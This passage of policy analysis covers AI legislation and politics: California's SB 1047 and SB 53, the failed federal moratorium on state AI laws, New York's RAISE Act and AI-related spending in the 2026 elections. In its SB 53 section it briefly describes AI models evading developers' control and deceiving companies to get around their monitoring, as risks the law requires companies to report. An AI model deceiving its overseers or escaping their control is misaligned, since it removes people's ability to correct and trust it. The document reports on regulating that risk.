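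The delay is evidence against a simple version of the claim that public backing makes rules last. An elected parliament had passed the high-risk duties after years of open debate, with support from unions and rights groups, but the EU still delayed them. The duties on makers of general-purpose models, which the experts' code explains, kept their original start date of August 2025. The missing standards partly explain the difference. But people whom an algorithm rejects for a job or a loan, like those in the 2023 letter to Sunak, must now wait until December 2027 for protection that was due in August 2026.

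## California's safety bills, SB 1047 and SB 53

California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, according to Governor Gavin Newsom's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), so a state law can reach much of the industry without action from Congress. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote two bills on severe risks from AI, and the legislature passed both. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024 and signed SB 53 exactly a year later. Because the author, the governor and several of the campaigning groups were the same for both bills, it is easier than usual to examine what changed.

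### What each bill required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) and *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) both use the threshold from President Biden's executive order, 10²⁶ computing operations, to identify the models they cover. Their other provisions have much less in common.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Training above 10²⁶ operations that cost over $100 million, or large-scale adaptation of such a model that cost over $10 million | Training above 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only to companies with annual revenue over $500 million |
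| Main duties | Safety plan, ability to shut the model down, risk assessment before release, yearly outside audit, incident reports within 72 hours | Published safety framework, a public report with each new model, incident reports within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Liability | Duty to take reasonable care; the state attorney general could sue for damages | No duty of care; the attorney general can seek penalties if a company breaks the disclosure rules or its own framework |
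| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of the training computation for a first violation that caused harm or an imminent threat, 30% for later ones | $1 million per violation |

SB 1047 would have required a company to write a safety plan before it began training a model. Before release, the company would have had to assess whether the model could cause a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The bill would have barred the company from releasing the model if that risk was unreasonable. It would also have required the company to publish each year's audit report, with trade secrets redacted.

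SB 53 requires a large company to write, publish and follow its own framework for handling catastrophic risk. It does not ban the release of models. The framework must cover ten listed subjects, including how the company protects unreleased models from theft, but the law sets no standard for any of them, so a company can limit its obligations under the framework by promising little.

SB 53's penalties are also much smaller than SB 1047's. Under SB 1047, a company that spent $100 million on computing to train a model would have risked a penalty of $10 million for a first harmful violation and $30 million for a later one. SB 53 limits penalties to $1 million, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the law's revenue threshold and a smaller share for larger companies.

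SB 53 addresses loss of control, the AI safety field's main concern, more explicitly than SB 1047 did. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". Companies must also tell the state's Office of Emergency Services if a model deceives them to get around their monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. SB 1047 dealt with loss of control through autonomous conduct that would be a crime if a human committed it.

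### Who wanted SB 1047 and who didn't

In California, a bill's sponsors are the outside groups that propose or champion it. The Senate Judiciary Committee named three for SB 1047: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the lobbying arm of the center that published the 2023 extinction statement; Encode Justice (since renamed Encode), the youth organisation that Leicht holds up as a model; and Economic Security California Action, which campaigns for economic justice.

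SAG-AFTRA, the union of film and television performers, became one of SB 1047's most prominent supporters. Newsom had just signed two bills on digital replicas of performers that the union wanted, according to The Verge Today. A group of well-known artists, many of them union members, thanked him and asked him to sign SB 1047 too, writing that it was "not about protecting artists — it’s about protecting everyone". The service workers' union SEIU California also backed the bill. More than a hundred current and former employees of leading AI companies signed a letter supporting it, some against their own employer's position.

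Wiener also negotiated with industry. Nathan Calvin, then a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, explained in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that the August 2024 amendments came out of talks with companies, academics and open-source developers. Anthropic, which had lobbied for changes, wrote afterwards that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", The American Prospect reported.

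The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz led the campaign against SB 1047. Google, OpenAI and the start-up investor Y Combinator also opposed it. Eight Democratic members of Congress from California asked Governor Newsom to veto the bill, and Nancy Pelosi came out against it a day later.

Opponents' most serious argument against SB 1047 concerned open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. Andreessen Horowitz wrote that the bill would "stifle open-source AI development", according to Fortune (2024). The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee replied that downloaded models would not need a built-in off switch. This addressed only part of the complaint, because developers would still have had to take reasonable care against severe harm from modified copies. The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li called the bill "well-meaning" but expected its penalties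 and limits on open-source work to harm innovation across the country, according to an article on Publicnow.

Other critics thought the bill served a doomsday lobby. Fortune noted that the quarrel could look like one between "doomers" and people who wanted AI to develop as fast as possible. Chamber of Progress, an industry group, objected in *SB 1047 passes amidst growing chorus of opposition* to holding back California's leading industry over a "theoretical scenario". The charge has some basis. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, helped draft the bill while advising Elon Musk's company xAI on safety, and Musk endorsed the bill days after the two discussed it. But the sponsors put their names on the bill, so their role was public. The actors and service workers who joined them had no obvious reason to serve a doomsday lobby, and the harms listed in the bill were weapons attacks,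 cyberattacks and crimes, not human extinction.

### Two polls, a month apart

Both camps claimed to have the public on their side. The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a research group that favours regulation, questioned 1,000 Californians on 9 July 2024. Its *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) described the bill as requiring companies to "conduct safety tests" and making them liable for catastrophic harm if they had not taken precautions. It then gave both sides' arguments, including the opponents' view that supporters were "fear mongering" and would burden small developers. After this, 59% were in favour of the bill and 20% against.

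A month later the polling firm Bold Decision questioned 1,005 likely voters. Its memo, *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024), does not name a client, but The American Prospect traced the poll to the California Chamber of Commerce. Respondents first read that AI could bring California $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million jobs, then that "small startup companies" could face fines in the tens of millions under SB 1047 for not carrying out orders from "state bureaucrats". The question gave no argument for the bill. This time 28% supported the bill and 46% opposed it.

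The chamber told The American Prospect that its wording came from the bill. The bill did allow fines of that size, but small start-ups do not spend $100 million on training a model. The chamber's mention of a new state agency was fairer, since AIPI's survey had also asked about a new division to oversee developers. In that survey, 53% supported the division.

Support was 31 percentage points lower in the second poll, far more than the margins of error (5.2 and 3.1 points) can explain. Californians had not turned against the bill over the summer either, since AIPI's *Poll* in early August found 65% in favour. Few respondents can have known much about SB 1047 beforehand, so each poll mostly measured reactions to its own description of the bill. A legislator could learn very little from either headline figure without seeing the question.

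A third poll dealt with this problem better. AIPI wrote the questions with Dean Ball, who was sceptical of the bill, and put them to 1,018 likely voters in mid-September. The questions described the safety protocols, the audits, the new state board and the attorney general's power to sue, followed by an argument from each side. AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* reports that 62% supported the bill and 25% opposed it. This poll deserves more weight than the others because Ball helped to word it. Its results were close to AIPI's earlier ones.

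However, the supporters' 37-point lead shrank as the same respondents heard more. After the pollsters set out further arguments, 54% agreed more with the supporters and 28% with the opponents. After the pollsters named prominent people and groups on each side, the figures were 48% and 33%, a lead of 15 points. A well-funded opposition campaign would supply the same kind of information.

The bill was popular when pollsters described it fairly, but it was not a high priority for voters, so majority support may not have worried the governor. In the July survey, 47% of respondents said that their state representative's support for the bill would make no difference to their vote. Another 38% said it would make them more likely to vote for that person, and 16% said more likely to vote against.

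### The veto

By September 2024 the legislature had passed SB 1047, and its opponents needed only to persuade Governor Gavin Newsom to veto it. Andreessen Horowitz hired a lobbyist whose birthday party Newsom had attended in breach of the state's COVID rules, and Y Combinator hired another with close ties to the governor. At this stage the industry relied on insider work, against a public campaign that the AI safety field had helped to build. Any estimate of the lobbyists' influence is a guess, because what they told Newsom is not public.

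In his veto message, Newsom agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. But he thought a law aimed only at the largest models could give people "a false sense of security", since smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He also criticised the bill for ignoring whether a company used its model in high-risk settings, and wanted rules based on "empirical evidence and science". Wiener replied in *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill* that he would have welcomed these comments while there was still time to amend the bill.

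Newsom objected to SB 1047's focus on large models, but he later signed SB 53, which has a similar focus. SB 53 also selects models by the computing power used to train them, regardless of how people use them, and applies its main duties only to large companies. His complaint about SB 1047's lack of evidence had more effect, because he set up a group of experts to provide evidence.

### Why SB 53 succeeded

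Fei-Fei Li, who had argued against SB 1047, led the group with Jennifer Chayes and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar. Their June 2025 report found growing evidence of risks from AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. It recommended more transparency, incident reports and whistleblower protections, but endorsed no bill. Wiener then expanded SB 53 to put these ideas into law. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* suggests that he took the report as a signal to go ahead. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) found key elements of the report in the final law.

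The report is only part of the explanation, because SB 53 lost some of what the experts had recommended. The July version required yearly outside audits from 2030, which the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee said followed the report's advice on third-party assessment. The final law dropped this requirement. According to the California Legislature's analysis, late amendments also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. Companies' assessments of the risks from models they use internally became confidential, and the state receives only summaries.

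A broader coalition is a weaker explanation. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2025) lists 48 supporters of SB 53, including at least a dozen AI safety organisations, the state's main union federation, the University of California and the California Democratic Party. Encode and Economic Security California Action sponsored both bills, and the Secure AI Project replaced the Center for AI Safety Action Fund as a sponsor for SB 53. But SB 1047 also had the support of unions and youth groups, and its best-known supporter, SAG-AFTRA, is not on the SB 53 list. Legislators were about equally willing to pass either bill. Early tallies in the Assembly were 41 to 9 for SB 1047 and 45 to 7 for SB 53. The Senate gave SB 53 final approval by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

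Industry opposition to SB 53 was softer than it had been to SB 1047. The eight opponents on the Senate's list are all trade or business associations, not AI companies, and Anthropic endorsed the bill. Some associations, including TechNet, said they would oppose it unless Wiener amended it. Chamber of Progress objected that the risk of AI evading human control was too abstract to regulate and that the paperwork would burden start-ups.

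Companies had less reason to fight SB 53 than SB 1047. The Secure AI Project and its allies argued that the bill's demands were "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing". Opposition was softer partly because the bill was weaker, so these are not separate reasons that it became law. The weaker content probably mattered most, and the report probably made it easier for Newsom to sign, because he could say that he was following experts he had chosen himself, one of whom had opposed SB 1047. It is impossible to know whether he would have signed the same text in 2024 without a report.

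This history fits poorly with the claim that broad coalitions weaken the original aim. The law still covers loss of control, and unions and children's advocates had no evident reason to oppose the audits and larger fines that were dropped, since those were burdens on companies. The history better supports the view that the two routes can help each other. The public campaign for SB 1047 failed, but Newsom responded to it by appointing experts, and campaigners then got part of the experts' advice enacted.

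### OpenAI's subpoenas

In October 2025, less than two weeks after Newsom signed SB 53, Nathan Calvin, by then Encode's general counsel, wrote on X that a sheriff's deputy had come to his home in August with a subpoena from OpenAI. He said it demanded his private messages with California legislators, college students and former OpenAI employees. One of the requests concerned SB 53, which the legislature was still considering in August.

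Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, had sued to block its conversion into a more conventional company. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied publicly that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk in that case without fully disclosing its funding. He said OpenAI wanted to know whether Encode was working with the company's competitors. He also said OpenAI had not opposed SB 53 and had only suggested ways to bring it into line with other rules.

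Calvin answered that Musk did not fund Encode and had nothing to do with its work on the bill. He accused OpenAI of using the lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate its critics, and Encode declined to hand over the documents. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a watchdog group that had also supported SB 53, also denied receiving money from Musk. He said OpenAI had asked him for a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee his group had talked to about the company's restructuring. NBC News reported that at least seven nonprofits had received subpoenas. Joshua Achiam, a senior OpenAI employee, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great".

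OpenAI had some grounds for asking about money. Musk had endorsed SB 1047, which Encode sponsored, and in 2015 had given $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, which also received a subpoena. Parties to a lawsuit may also seek evidence from outsiders. But a list of donors and any correspondence with Musk would have answered the question Kwon said he was asking. Messages to legislators about a bill have little bearing on that question, and a small nonprofit that has to pay lawyers to protect such messages may hesitate to back another bill.

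Encode had never hidden its aims. Its name was on both bills, and it had filed its brief in open court. The incident counts against the idea that hidden aims cause suspicion. It fits Ngo's argument better, because OpenAI suspected that a rival's money was behind positions Encode had taken openly. Fuller disclosure of Encode's donors might have weakened OpenAI's excuse, though a company looking for leverage over its critics could have found another.

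### The laws of September 2026

On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405. From 2029, AB 1405 requires auditors to register with the state before they audit a company's compliance with California's AI laws. They may not audit their own earlier work, have a financial interest that would impair their judgement, or assign anyone who was responsible for the same matters at the company within the past year. SB 813 sets up a voluntary higher tier of state-approved auditors, which the law calls independent verification organisations.

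California now regulates who may audit AI companies, but neither law requires a company to hire an auditor. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that a voluntary audit may help reduce a company's legal liability for harm. SB 1047 would have required an audit every year.

OpenAI supported both laws and asked Congress for mandatory national safety rules, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). Two years earlier, the company had opposed SB 1047, which would have required audits. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association that had also opposed SB 53, thought California was adding to a patchwork of rules while national and international standards were still developing.

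Civil society was much less visible than it had been in 2024. Neither Xinhua nor CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* quotes a union, consumer group or safety nonprofit for or against the auditor laws. CBS News quotes Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, as saying the state could not expect industry "to simply grade its own homework". Companies can still choose to assess themselves as long as audits are voluntary.

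The White House accord of the same month lets each company choose its auditor. California's independence rules could help fill this gap if they covered the accord's audits, but they apply only to audits of controls that state law requires.

On 18 September, Newsom issued an executive order that brought some of the deadlines forward by about a year and convened another expert group to suggest how to strengthen the state's AI safety laws. The order also raises the possibility of placing auditors inside frontier AI companies and of requiring a "kill switch" that the government could verify. The kill switch resembles the shutdown duty in SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed.

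Organised groups had more obvious success with a workplace law. The California Federation of Labor Unions sponsored SB 947, which stops employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss people. The California Chamber of Commerce led the opposition, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*, arguing that the bill's definitions were too broad for employers to comply with. Newsom had vetoed a similar bill in 2025 but signed this one on 30 September 2026, the last day he could act on it. The unions got a binding rule in the same month that the safety field got a register of auditors whose use is optional.

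## The federal ban on state AI laws and the 2026 elections

Congress can stop California from enforcing its AI laws. In the summer of 2025, while SB 53 was still before the state legislature, Congress came close to suspending nearly all state AI laws for ten years. AI safety groups, unions, churches, musicians and right-wing populists fought the plan, and it failed. Technology investors then put large sums into the 2026 elections to get lighter rules, and donors worried about AI safety spent heavily against them.

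### A ten-year ban in a tax bill

AP's *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025) credits the idea of a federal ban on state AI laws to Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a conservative-leaning think tank, who proposed it in 2024. Supporters argued that companies could not develop AI under fifty sets of rules, and that Congress needed time to write a single national set. In May 2025 House Republicans added the ban to President Trump's tax and spending bill. It would have stopped states from enforcing almost any law on AI systems or automated decisions, without replacing those laws with federal rules.

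The House passed the bill by 215 votes to 214, according to The Deep Dive's *State Lawmakers Push Back on Trump AI Regulation Ban*. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, admitted about two weeks later that she had not known the ban was in it and would have voted no, which would have defeated the bill. The ban's supporters had relied on insider work, which succeeded in the House partly because so few people were watching.

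The ban was harder to get through the Senate. A budget bill can pass there with a simple majority, but its provisions have to concern federal spending or revenue. A plain ban on state laws does not, so Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who chaired the Commerce Committee, turned it into a condition on federal money. Under his committee's text of 5 June, states that wanted a share of $500 million in new broadband funding could not regulate AI, according to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*.

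Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025) reports that opponents also warned of a risk to the whole $42 billion broadband programme, not only to the new $500 million. This meant that senators from rural states had to consider their constituents' internet connections, even if they had no interest in AI.

Many state officials opposed the ban, including 40 attorneys general and 17 Republican governors, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now*. In June, 260 state legislators from all 50 states signed a letter to Congress. MacKenzie's *State Lawmakers Urge Congress to Drop AI Law Preemption* counts 130 Republicans, 129 Democrats and one independent among them. Many of them had laws to protect. In Woolf's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, says her legislature had just passed protections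 for children and would not meet again for two years.

Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025) reported that the ban was the top priority of large technology companies including Microsoft and Meta. Trump's technology advisers also supported it. Within the industry, however, Anthropic lobbied against the ban, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, criticised it in the New York Times. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* relayed reports that the White House was annoyed.

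### The last two days

By late June most of the Senate's 47 Democrats opposed the ban, so its opponents needed only four of the 53 Republicans. Josh Hawley of Missouri had promised on Steve Bannon's podcast to get the ban removed from the bill, according to The Texas Tribune (2025), and Rand Paul of Kentucky also opposed it. The loudest Republican critic was Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose state had recently passed a law to protect musicians from AI imitations of their voices.

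On Sunday 29 June Blackburn made a deal with Cruz to shorten the ban from ten years to five and exempt state laws on child safety and on the use of an artist's likeness. According to Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?*, she also hoped the deal would help her own child safety bill through Cruz's committee.

The new text spared those state laws only if they did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. A law against cloning a singer's voice burdens AI systems by design, so a company could have argued in court that the exemption did not cover it. That night LawAI, an organisation of lawyers who work on AI policy, published an analysis concluding that the text might not protect the laws Blackburn cared about. On Monday, advocacy groups sent the analysis to Senate leaders. More than 130 organisations, including Common Sense Media, the NAACP and several musicians'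 associations, signed a letter that made the same objection.

Nguyen reconstructs that Monday in *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium*, published in The Verge. At 8 a.m., Mike Davis, a conservative lawyer close to Trump, phoned Bannon and asked for the first hour of his show. Bannon had thought the matter was settled, but Davis told him the compromise was worse than the original. The two spent the day urging viewers to call their senators about an "AI amnesty". Davis later said 3,000 people had made 9,000 contacts.

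Bannon also phoned Blackburn to promise his audience's support if she left the deal. Davis urged Trump's staff to keep the president quiet, and told AP that he had texted Trump directly. By the evening Blackburn had called the deal "not acceptable", and an hour later she filed an amendment with Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, to delete the ban entirely. Lobbyists waited through the night for Trump to endorse the ban, but he never did.

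At about four in the morning on 1 July, senators, including Cruz himself, voted 99 to 1 to delete the ban on state AI laws. Only Thom Tillis, who had just announced his retirement, voted to keep it.

Far fewer senators opposed the ban than that margin suggests. By Nguyen's count, the Senate was split 50 to 50 until Susan Collins, a moderate Republican from Maine, signed on to Blackburn's amendment. Once the ban was sure to lose, its remaining supporters had little to gain from voting for it and would have had to explain that vote to their own states' governors and attorneys general.

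### Who stopped it

People who followed the fight disagree about what changed Blackburn's mind. IAPP's *A view from DC* points to the letter from the 130 organisations. Republican staffers and lobbyists told Nguyen that Bannon and Davis deserved all the credit, and Jason Van Beek, the chief lobbyist of the Future of Life Institute, in effect told Nguyen the same. Blackburn's office disputed that Bannon had persuaded her. These accounts are compatible if the lawyers gave her a reason to leave the deal and Bannon's audience made it safer for a Republican to do so.

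AI safety groups had done much of the preparation. *Bipartisan lawmakers from 50 states tell Congress* lists Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which lobbies for AI safeguards, among the organisers of the state legislators' letter. The others included Common Sense Media and Mothers Against Media Addiction. ARI's *GOP state lawmakers push back on AI law moratorium* reports that ARI helped to gather more than 25,000 voter petitions. That is almost three times the number of contacts Davis claimed, although the petitions did not all arrive on the decisive day.

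LawAI's analysis was classic insider work, in which specialists explain a new text to people who have only hours to understand it. It would probably have achieved much less if other groups had not spread it and people had not called their senators. The callers also had a stronger case because specialists had read the text closely. The episode is one of the clearest examples since 2023 of how insider work and public campaigning can help each other.

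Transformer nevertheless called the outcome a victory for "anti-tech groups" more than for AI safety. Blackburn had accepted the deal as long as she thought it protected children and artists. Transformer's writer bet that the ban would have passed if it had covered only rules on extreme risks, such as those in SB 1047. He may well be right, although some of the ban's opponents on the right had larger worries. Greene objected that nobody knew what AI would be able to do in ten years. Joe Allen, who works on Bannon's show, told Woolf that trying to build something greater than the human mind was among "the most blasphemous endeavors". Many AI safety researchers also fear that project, though few would describe it in those words.

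The safety groups got everything they wanted from the coalition, since the ban's defeat removed an obstacle to SB 53. Their success is weak evidence about whether broad coalitions dilute the safety agenda, because the partners only had to agree on deleting a clause. As Amba Kak said in AI Now Institute's *Why the AI moratorium’s defeat may signal a new political era*, people can easily agree on what they don't want. The victory also hurt some partners. IAPP reported that the leaders of the two commerce committees were frustrated with Blackburn's reversal, and that her bills on children's safety and artists' likenesses had become much less likely to advance.

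Leicht attributes the defeat to opposition that senators thought was genuine, and he is right that such opposition was hard to dismiss. A Republican attorney general can want to enforce a state law without any influence from donors. But Leicht is wrong if "genuine" means that nobody organised the opposition. Advocacy groups recruited the legislators and told the press that they had done so, and the callers rang because Davis asked them to. Being organised did not discredit the opposition in this case, probably because the people recruited had obvious reasons of their own to object.

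### A second attempt, and an executive order

In November 2025 Trump asked Congress to revive the ban, according to Insurance Journal's *Dozens of State Attorneys General Urge Congress Not to Block AI Laws* (2025). Its supporters hoped to attach it to the defence bill. Congress passes that bill every year, so a clause in it can become law without a separate vote.

On 25 November, 36 state attorneys general asked Congress to reject a federal ban on state AI laws (National Association of Attorneys General, *Bipartisan Coalition of 36 State Attorneys General Opposes Federal Ban*, 2025). They warned of "disastrous consequences" if AI went unregulated (Reuters, *Dozens of state attorneys general urge US Congress not to block AI*, 2025) and mentioned scams and chatbots that behave inappropriately with children (JURIST, *Attorneys general warn against blocking state AI regulation*, 2025). UnHerd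 (2025) found the same unlikely alliance against the ban as in the summer, including Bannon, Hawley and the governors of California and Florida.

Congress left the ban out of the final defence bill. By then the press had described in detail how advocacy groups organised against the first ban, but the coalition still held together. This is modest evidence against Leicht's fear that such exposure would discredit popular opposition. The evidence would be stronger if the press had exposed the attorneys general, who answer to their own voters.

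On 11 December 2025 Trump instead signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered too burdensome. States with laws on that list could lose part of their broadband money, a condition that senators had rejected in July and that Trump revived without a vote. He also asked his advisers to draft a federal law that would override conflicting state laws, except those on child safety. An executive order cannot itself cancel a state law, which only Congress or a court can do.

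By the November 2026 elections, Congress had not agreed on a single national AI standard. A preemption law outside a budget bill would normally need 60 votes in the Senate, which requires support from both parties. Jesse Hunt, a spokesman for the industry's main super PAC network, has pointed out that federal AI regulation needs 60 votes too. Without a deal, state laws stay in force unless a court strikes them down, so companies that want one light national rule need Congress to pass it. Reason counted nearly 100 state AI laws in July 2025, with nearly 1,000 more proposed.

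### New York's RAISE Act

New York's RAISE Act was one of the state laws that the federal government had failed to stop. Its lead sponsor was Alex Bores, a Democratic assemblyman with a graduate degree in computer science. The state legislature passed the bill in June 2025. That version would have barred companies from releasing a frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of severe harm, and would have allowed fines of up to $30 million for repeated violations. The Software and Information Industry Association, a trade group, had urged legislators to withdraw the bill.

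Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, after negotiating changes that brought it much closer to California's SB 53. Both laws require large developers to publish and follow their own safety plans. New York requires developers to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, while California usually allows 15 days. Fines under the RAISE Act can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act also creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee the companies. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

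Bores was by then running for Congress in New York's 12th district, a safely Democratic seat in Manhattan. He promised independent safety tests for frontier models and a possible "kill switch" for emergencies. In April 2026 he added a plan to tax AI and pay the proceeds to people who lose work to AI.

### Leading the Future

In August 2025, less than two months after the Senate vote, technology investors launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs that wants a single set of federal rules and light regulation. It copied Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that spent more than $40 million in 2024 against Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio. Brown lost his seat, and other politicians took that as a warning.

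The network has a main super PAC, a branch for each party, and a nonprofit called Build American AI that does not have to name its donors. The network's largest known donors are the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the firm's two founders, OpenAI president Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna. Brockman gives in a "personal capacity", and OpenAI says it is staying out of the elections.

Figures for the network's money vary by source. HR NEWS (2026), in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms*, contrasts the $125 million that the network said it raised in the second half of 2025 with the $50.3 million in its main committee's official filing. Some of the roughly $75 million difference may have been pledges or money for other parts of the network. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Leading the Future announced commitments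 of $140 million but spent at least $54 million on the elections. Large claims were useful to it whether or not it had the money, because politicians who fear a $140 million campaign may avoid votes that would provoke one.

### The rival committees

Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who had fought the ban as president of ARI, set up the main rival network with Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman. The network's central nonprofit, Public First Action, passes money to three super PACs: one that is nonpartisan, one that supports Democrats and one that supports Republicans.

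Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026 but forbade it to spend the money on election advertisements. Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* revealed this restriction about two months later, after newspapers had assumed the money would pay for such advertisements. A second gift, with the same restriction, brought Anthropic's total to $40 million (Anthropic, 2026). In April, Anthropic also set up an ordinary political action committee, to which each employee may give up to $5,000 a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026).

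In April, Transformer asked whether the Public First network was a "paper tiger", since its super PACs had reported spending only $3.48 million. At the end of June, Public First Action said it had raised more than $80 million, a quarter of it in the previous ten days (Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026)). Public First says it spent over $63 million on the midterms. If both groups' totals are right, it had outspent Leading the Future by November.

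### The primary of June 2026

Bores's main opponent was Micah Lasher, another state assemblyman. Lasher had worked for Hochul and for the retiring congressman, Jerry Nadler, and both endorsed him. Leading the Future spent its money attacking Bores, the only candidate it had opposed by the time of the June vote. Its advertisements criticised him for having worked at Palantir, a data company with large government contracts, even though Joe Lonsdale, a Palantir co-founder, was one of the network's donors.

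Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics* gives the main sums.

| Spender | Aim | Backers | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Defeat Bores | Andreessen Horowitz, the Brockmans and others | more than $8 million |
| Michael Bloomberg | Elect Lasher | His own fortune | at least $10 million |
| Jobs and Democracy PAC | Elect Bores | Public First Action's network | more than $13 million |
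| You Can Push Back | Elect Bores | Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency executive | $3.3 million |
| DREAM NYC | Elect Bores | AI workers and people linked to effective altruism and AI safety | $2.5 million |

Lasher won on 23 June by 39% to about 35%. The committees supporting Bores spent more than twice as much as Leading the Future, so news accounts in which AI industry money defeated a champion of regulation leave out more than half the spending. If Bloomberg's money is counted on Lasher's side, the two sides spent about the same, which makes the race a poor test of the effect of campaign spending.

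The attacks may also have helped Bores. Bettors on the prediction market Kalshi gave him a 10% chance of winning when Leading the Future entered the race in November 2025, and a 31% chance the day before the vote. He was nine points behind in an independent poll in April, and the candidates were within four points of each other in polls in May. The attacks made the race a national story and brought him sympathetic coverage and donors. But Bores was also becoming better known through ordinary campaigning, and much of the spending in his support came late, so nobody can say how much of his gain came from the backlash against the attacks.

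Lasher also favoured regulating AI, so Manhattan's voters were not choosing between regulation and none. He promised to support a national halt to the construction of data centres, the buildings full of computers on which AI runs. He also wanted limits on the government's use of AI and insurance for workers whose wages fell. Voters who disliked the AI industry could comfortably choose either man.

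### The November results

Democrats decisively won the midterm elections of 3 November and took control of the House. Of the 48 congressional candidates Leading the Future supported, 41 (85%) had won when NDTV Profit published its count, with two races still undecided. Of the 17 candidates Public First supported, 10 (59%) won.

These percentages are very weak evidence of influence, because a donor who supports only favourites will nearly always win. Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. According to an analysis by The Intercept, relayed by HR NEWS, the two networks put $50.7 million into primaries and only 5% of their direct spending into contested general election races. A primary is often a better use of money than a general election, since few people vote in it and many don't know the candidates. But the analysis also found that both networks cut back sharply once they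 saw how unpopular AI and data centres had become.

Leading the Future did badly when it took risks. It and a closely linked committee spent $4.8 million backing Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, who lost in a state Trump had won by 18 points in 2024 (UA.News, *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*). Two Republican House candidates, in Montana and North Carolina, also lost after the network had spent more than $500,000 on each. Public First also had mixed results, and several of the Republicans it backed lost.

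Bores lost in June, but two other legislators who wrote state AI laws won seats in Congress, so writing such a law does not necessarily end a political career. Scott Wiener won a House seat in California after Public First gave $3 million to a committee supporting him. Manny Rutinel won in Colorado, where he made his work on AI regulation central to his campaign.

### Money, data centres or safety?

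The strongest evidence of opposition to data centres comes from ballot measures about them. Forty-three cities voted to restrict their construction, according to NDTV Profit. People who live near a proposed data centre worry about noise, water and, above all, electricity bills, and they can oppose it without having any opinion about superintelligence.

It is harder to show that data centres decided elections for Congress. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, name Democrats in Texas, Ohio, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania who campaigned on the subject and won. One was Sherrod Brown, whom Fairshake had made an example of two years earlier. But Democrats also won that day in places where they had seemed to have no chance, so many of these candidates might have won anyway. A fair test would compare them with Democrats in similar districts who ignored data centres, rather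 than rely on explanations from the winners and the groups that had supported them.

Exit polls suggest that AI mattered more to voters than before. In NBC's exit poll, two-thirds said AI would do society more harm than good. In exit polling cited by the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*, 56% called AI and data centres "crucial" or a major factor in their decision. That seems to contradict HR NEWS, which reported just before the election that voters did not rank AI high among the issues that would decide their votes. The likely explanation is that people will call many issues a major factor when asked about each one separately, but can rank only a few of them first. The 56% figure also combines AI with data centres, so some of these voters may have been thinking about data centres' effect on their electricity bills.

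There is less evidence that fear of severe risks moved votes. Some successful candidates talked about these risks. Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia, who won easily, said in his victory speech that technology billionaires were building bunkers while warning that their creation might cause human extinction, though he was complaining about wealth as much as danger. Bores made AI safety more central to his campaign than almost any other candidate and lost narrowly, but his main opponent had also promised to stand up to the industry.

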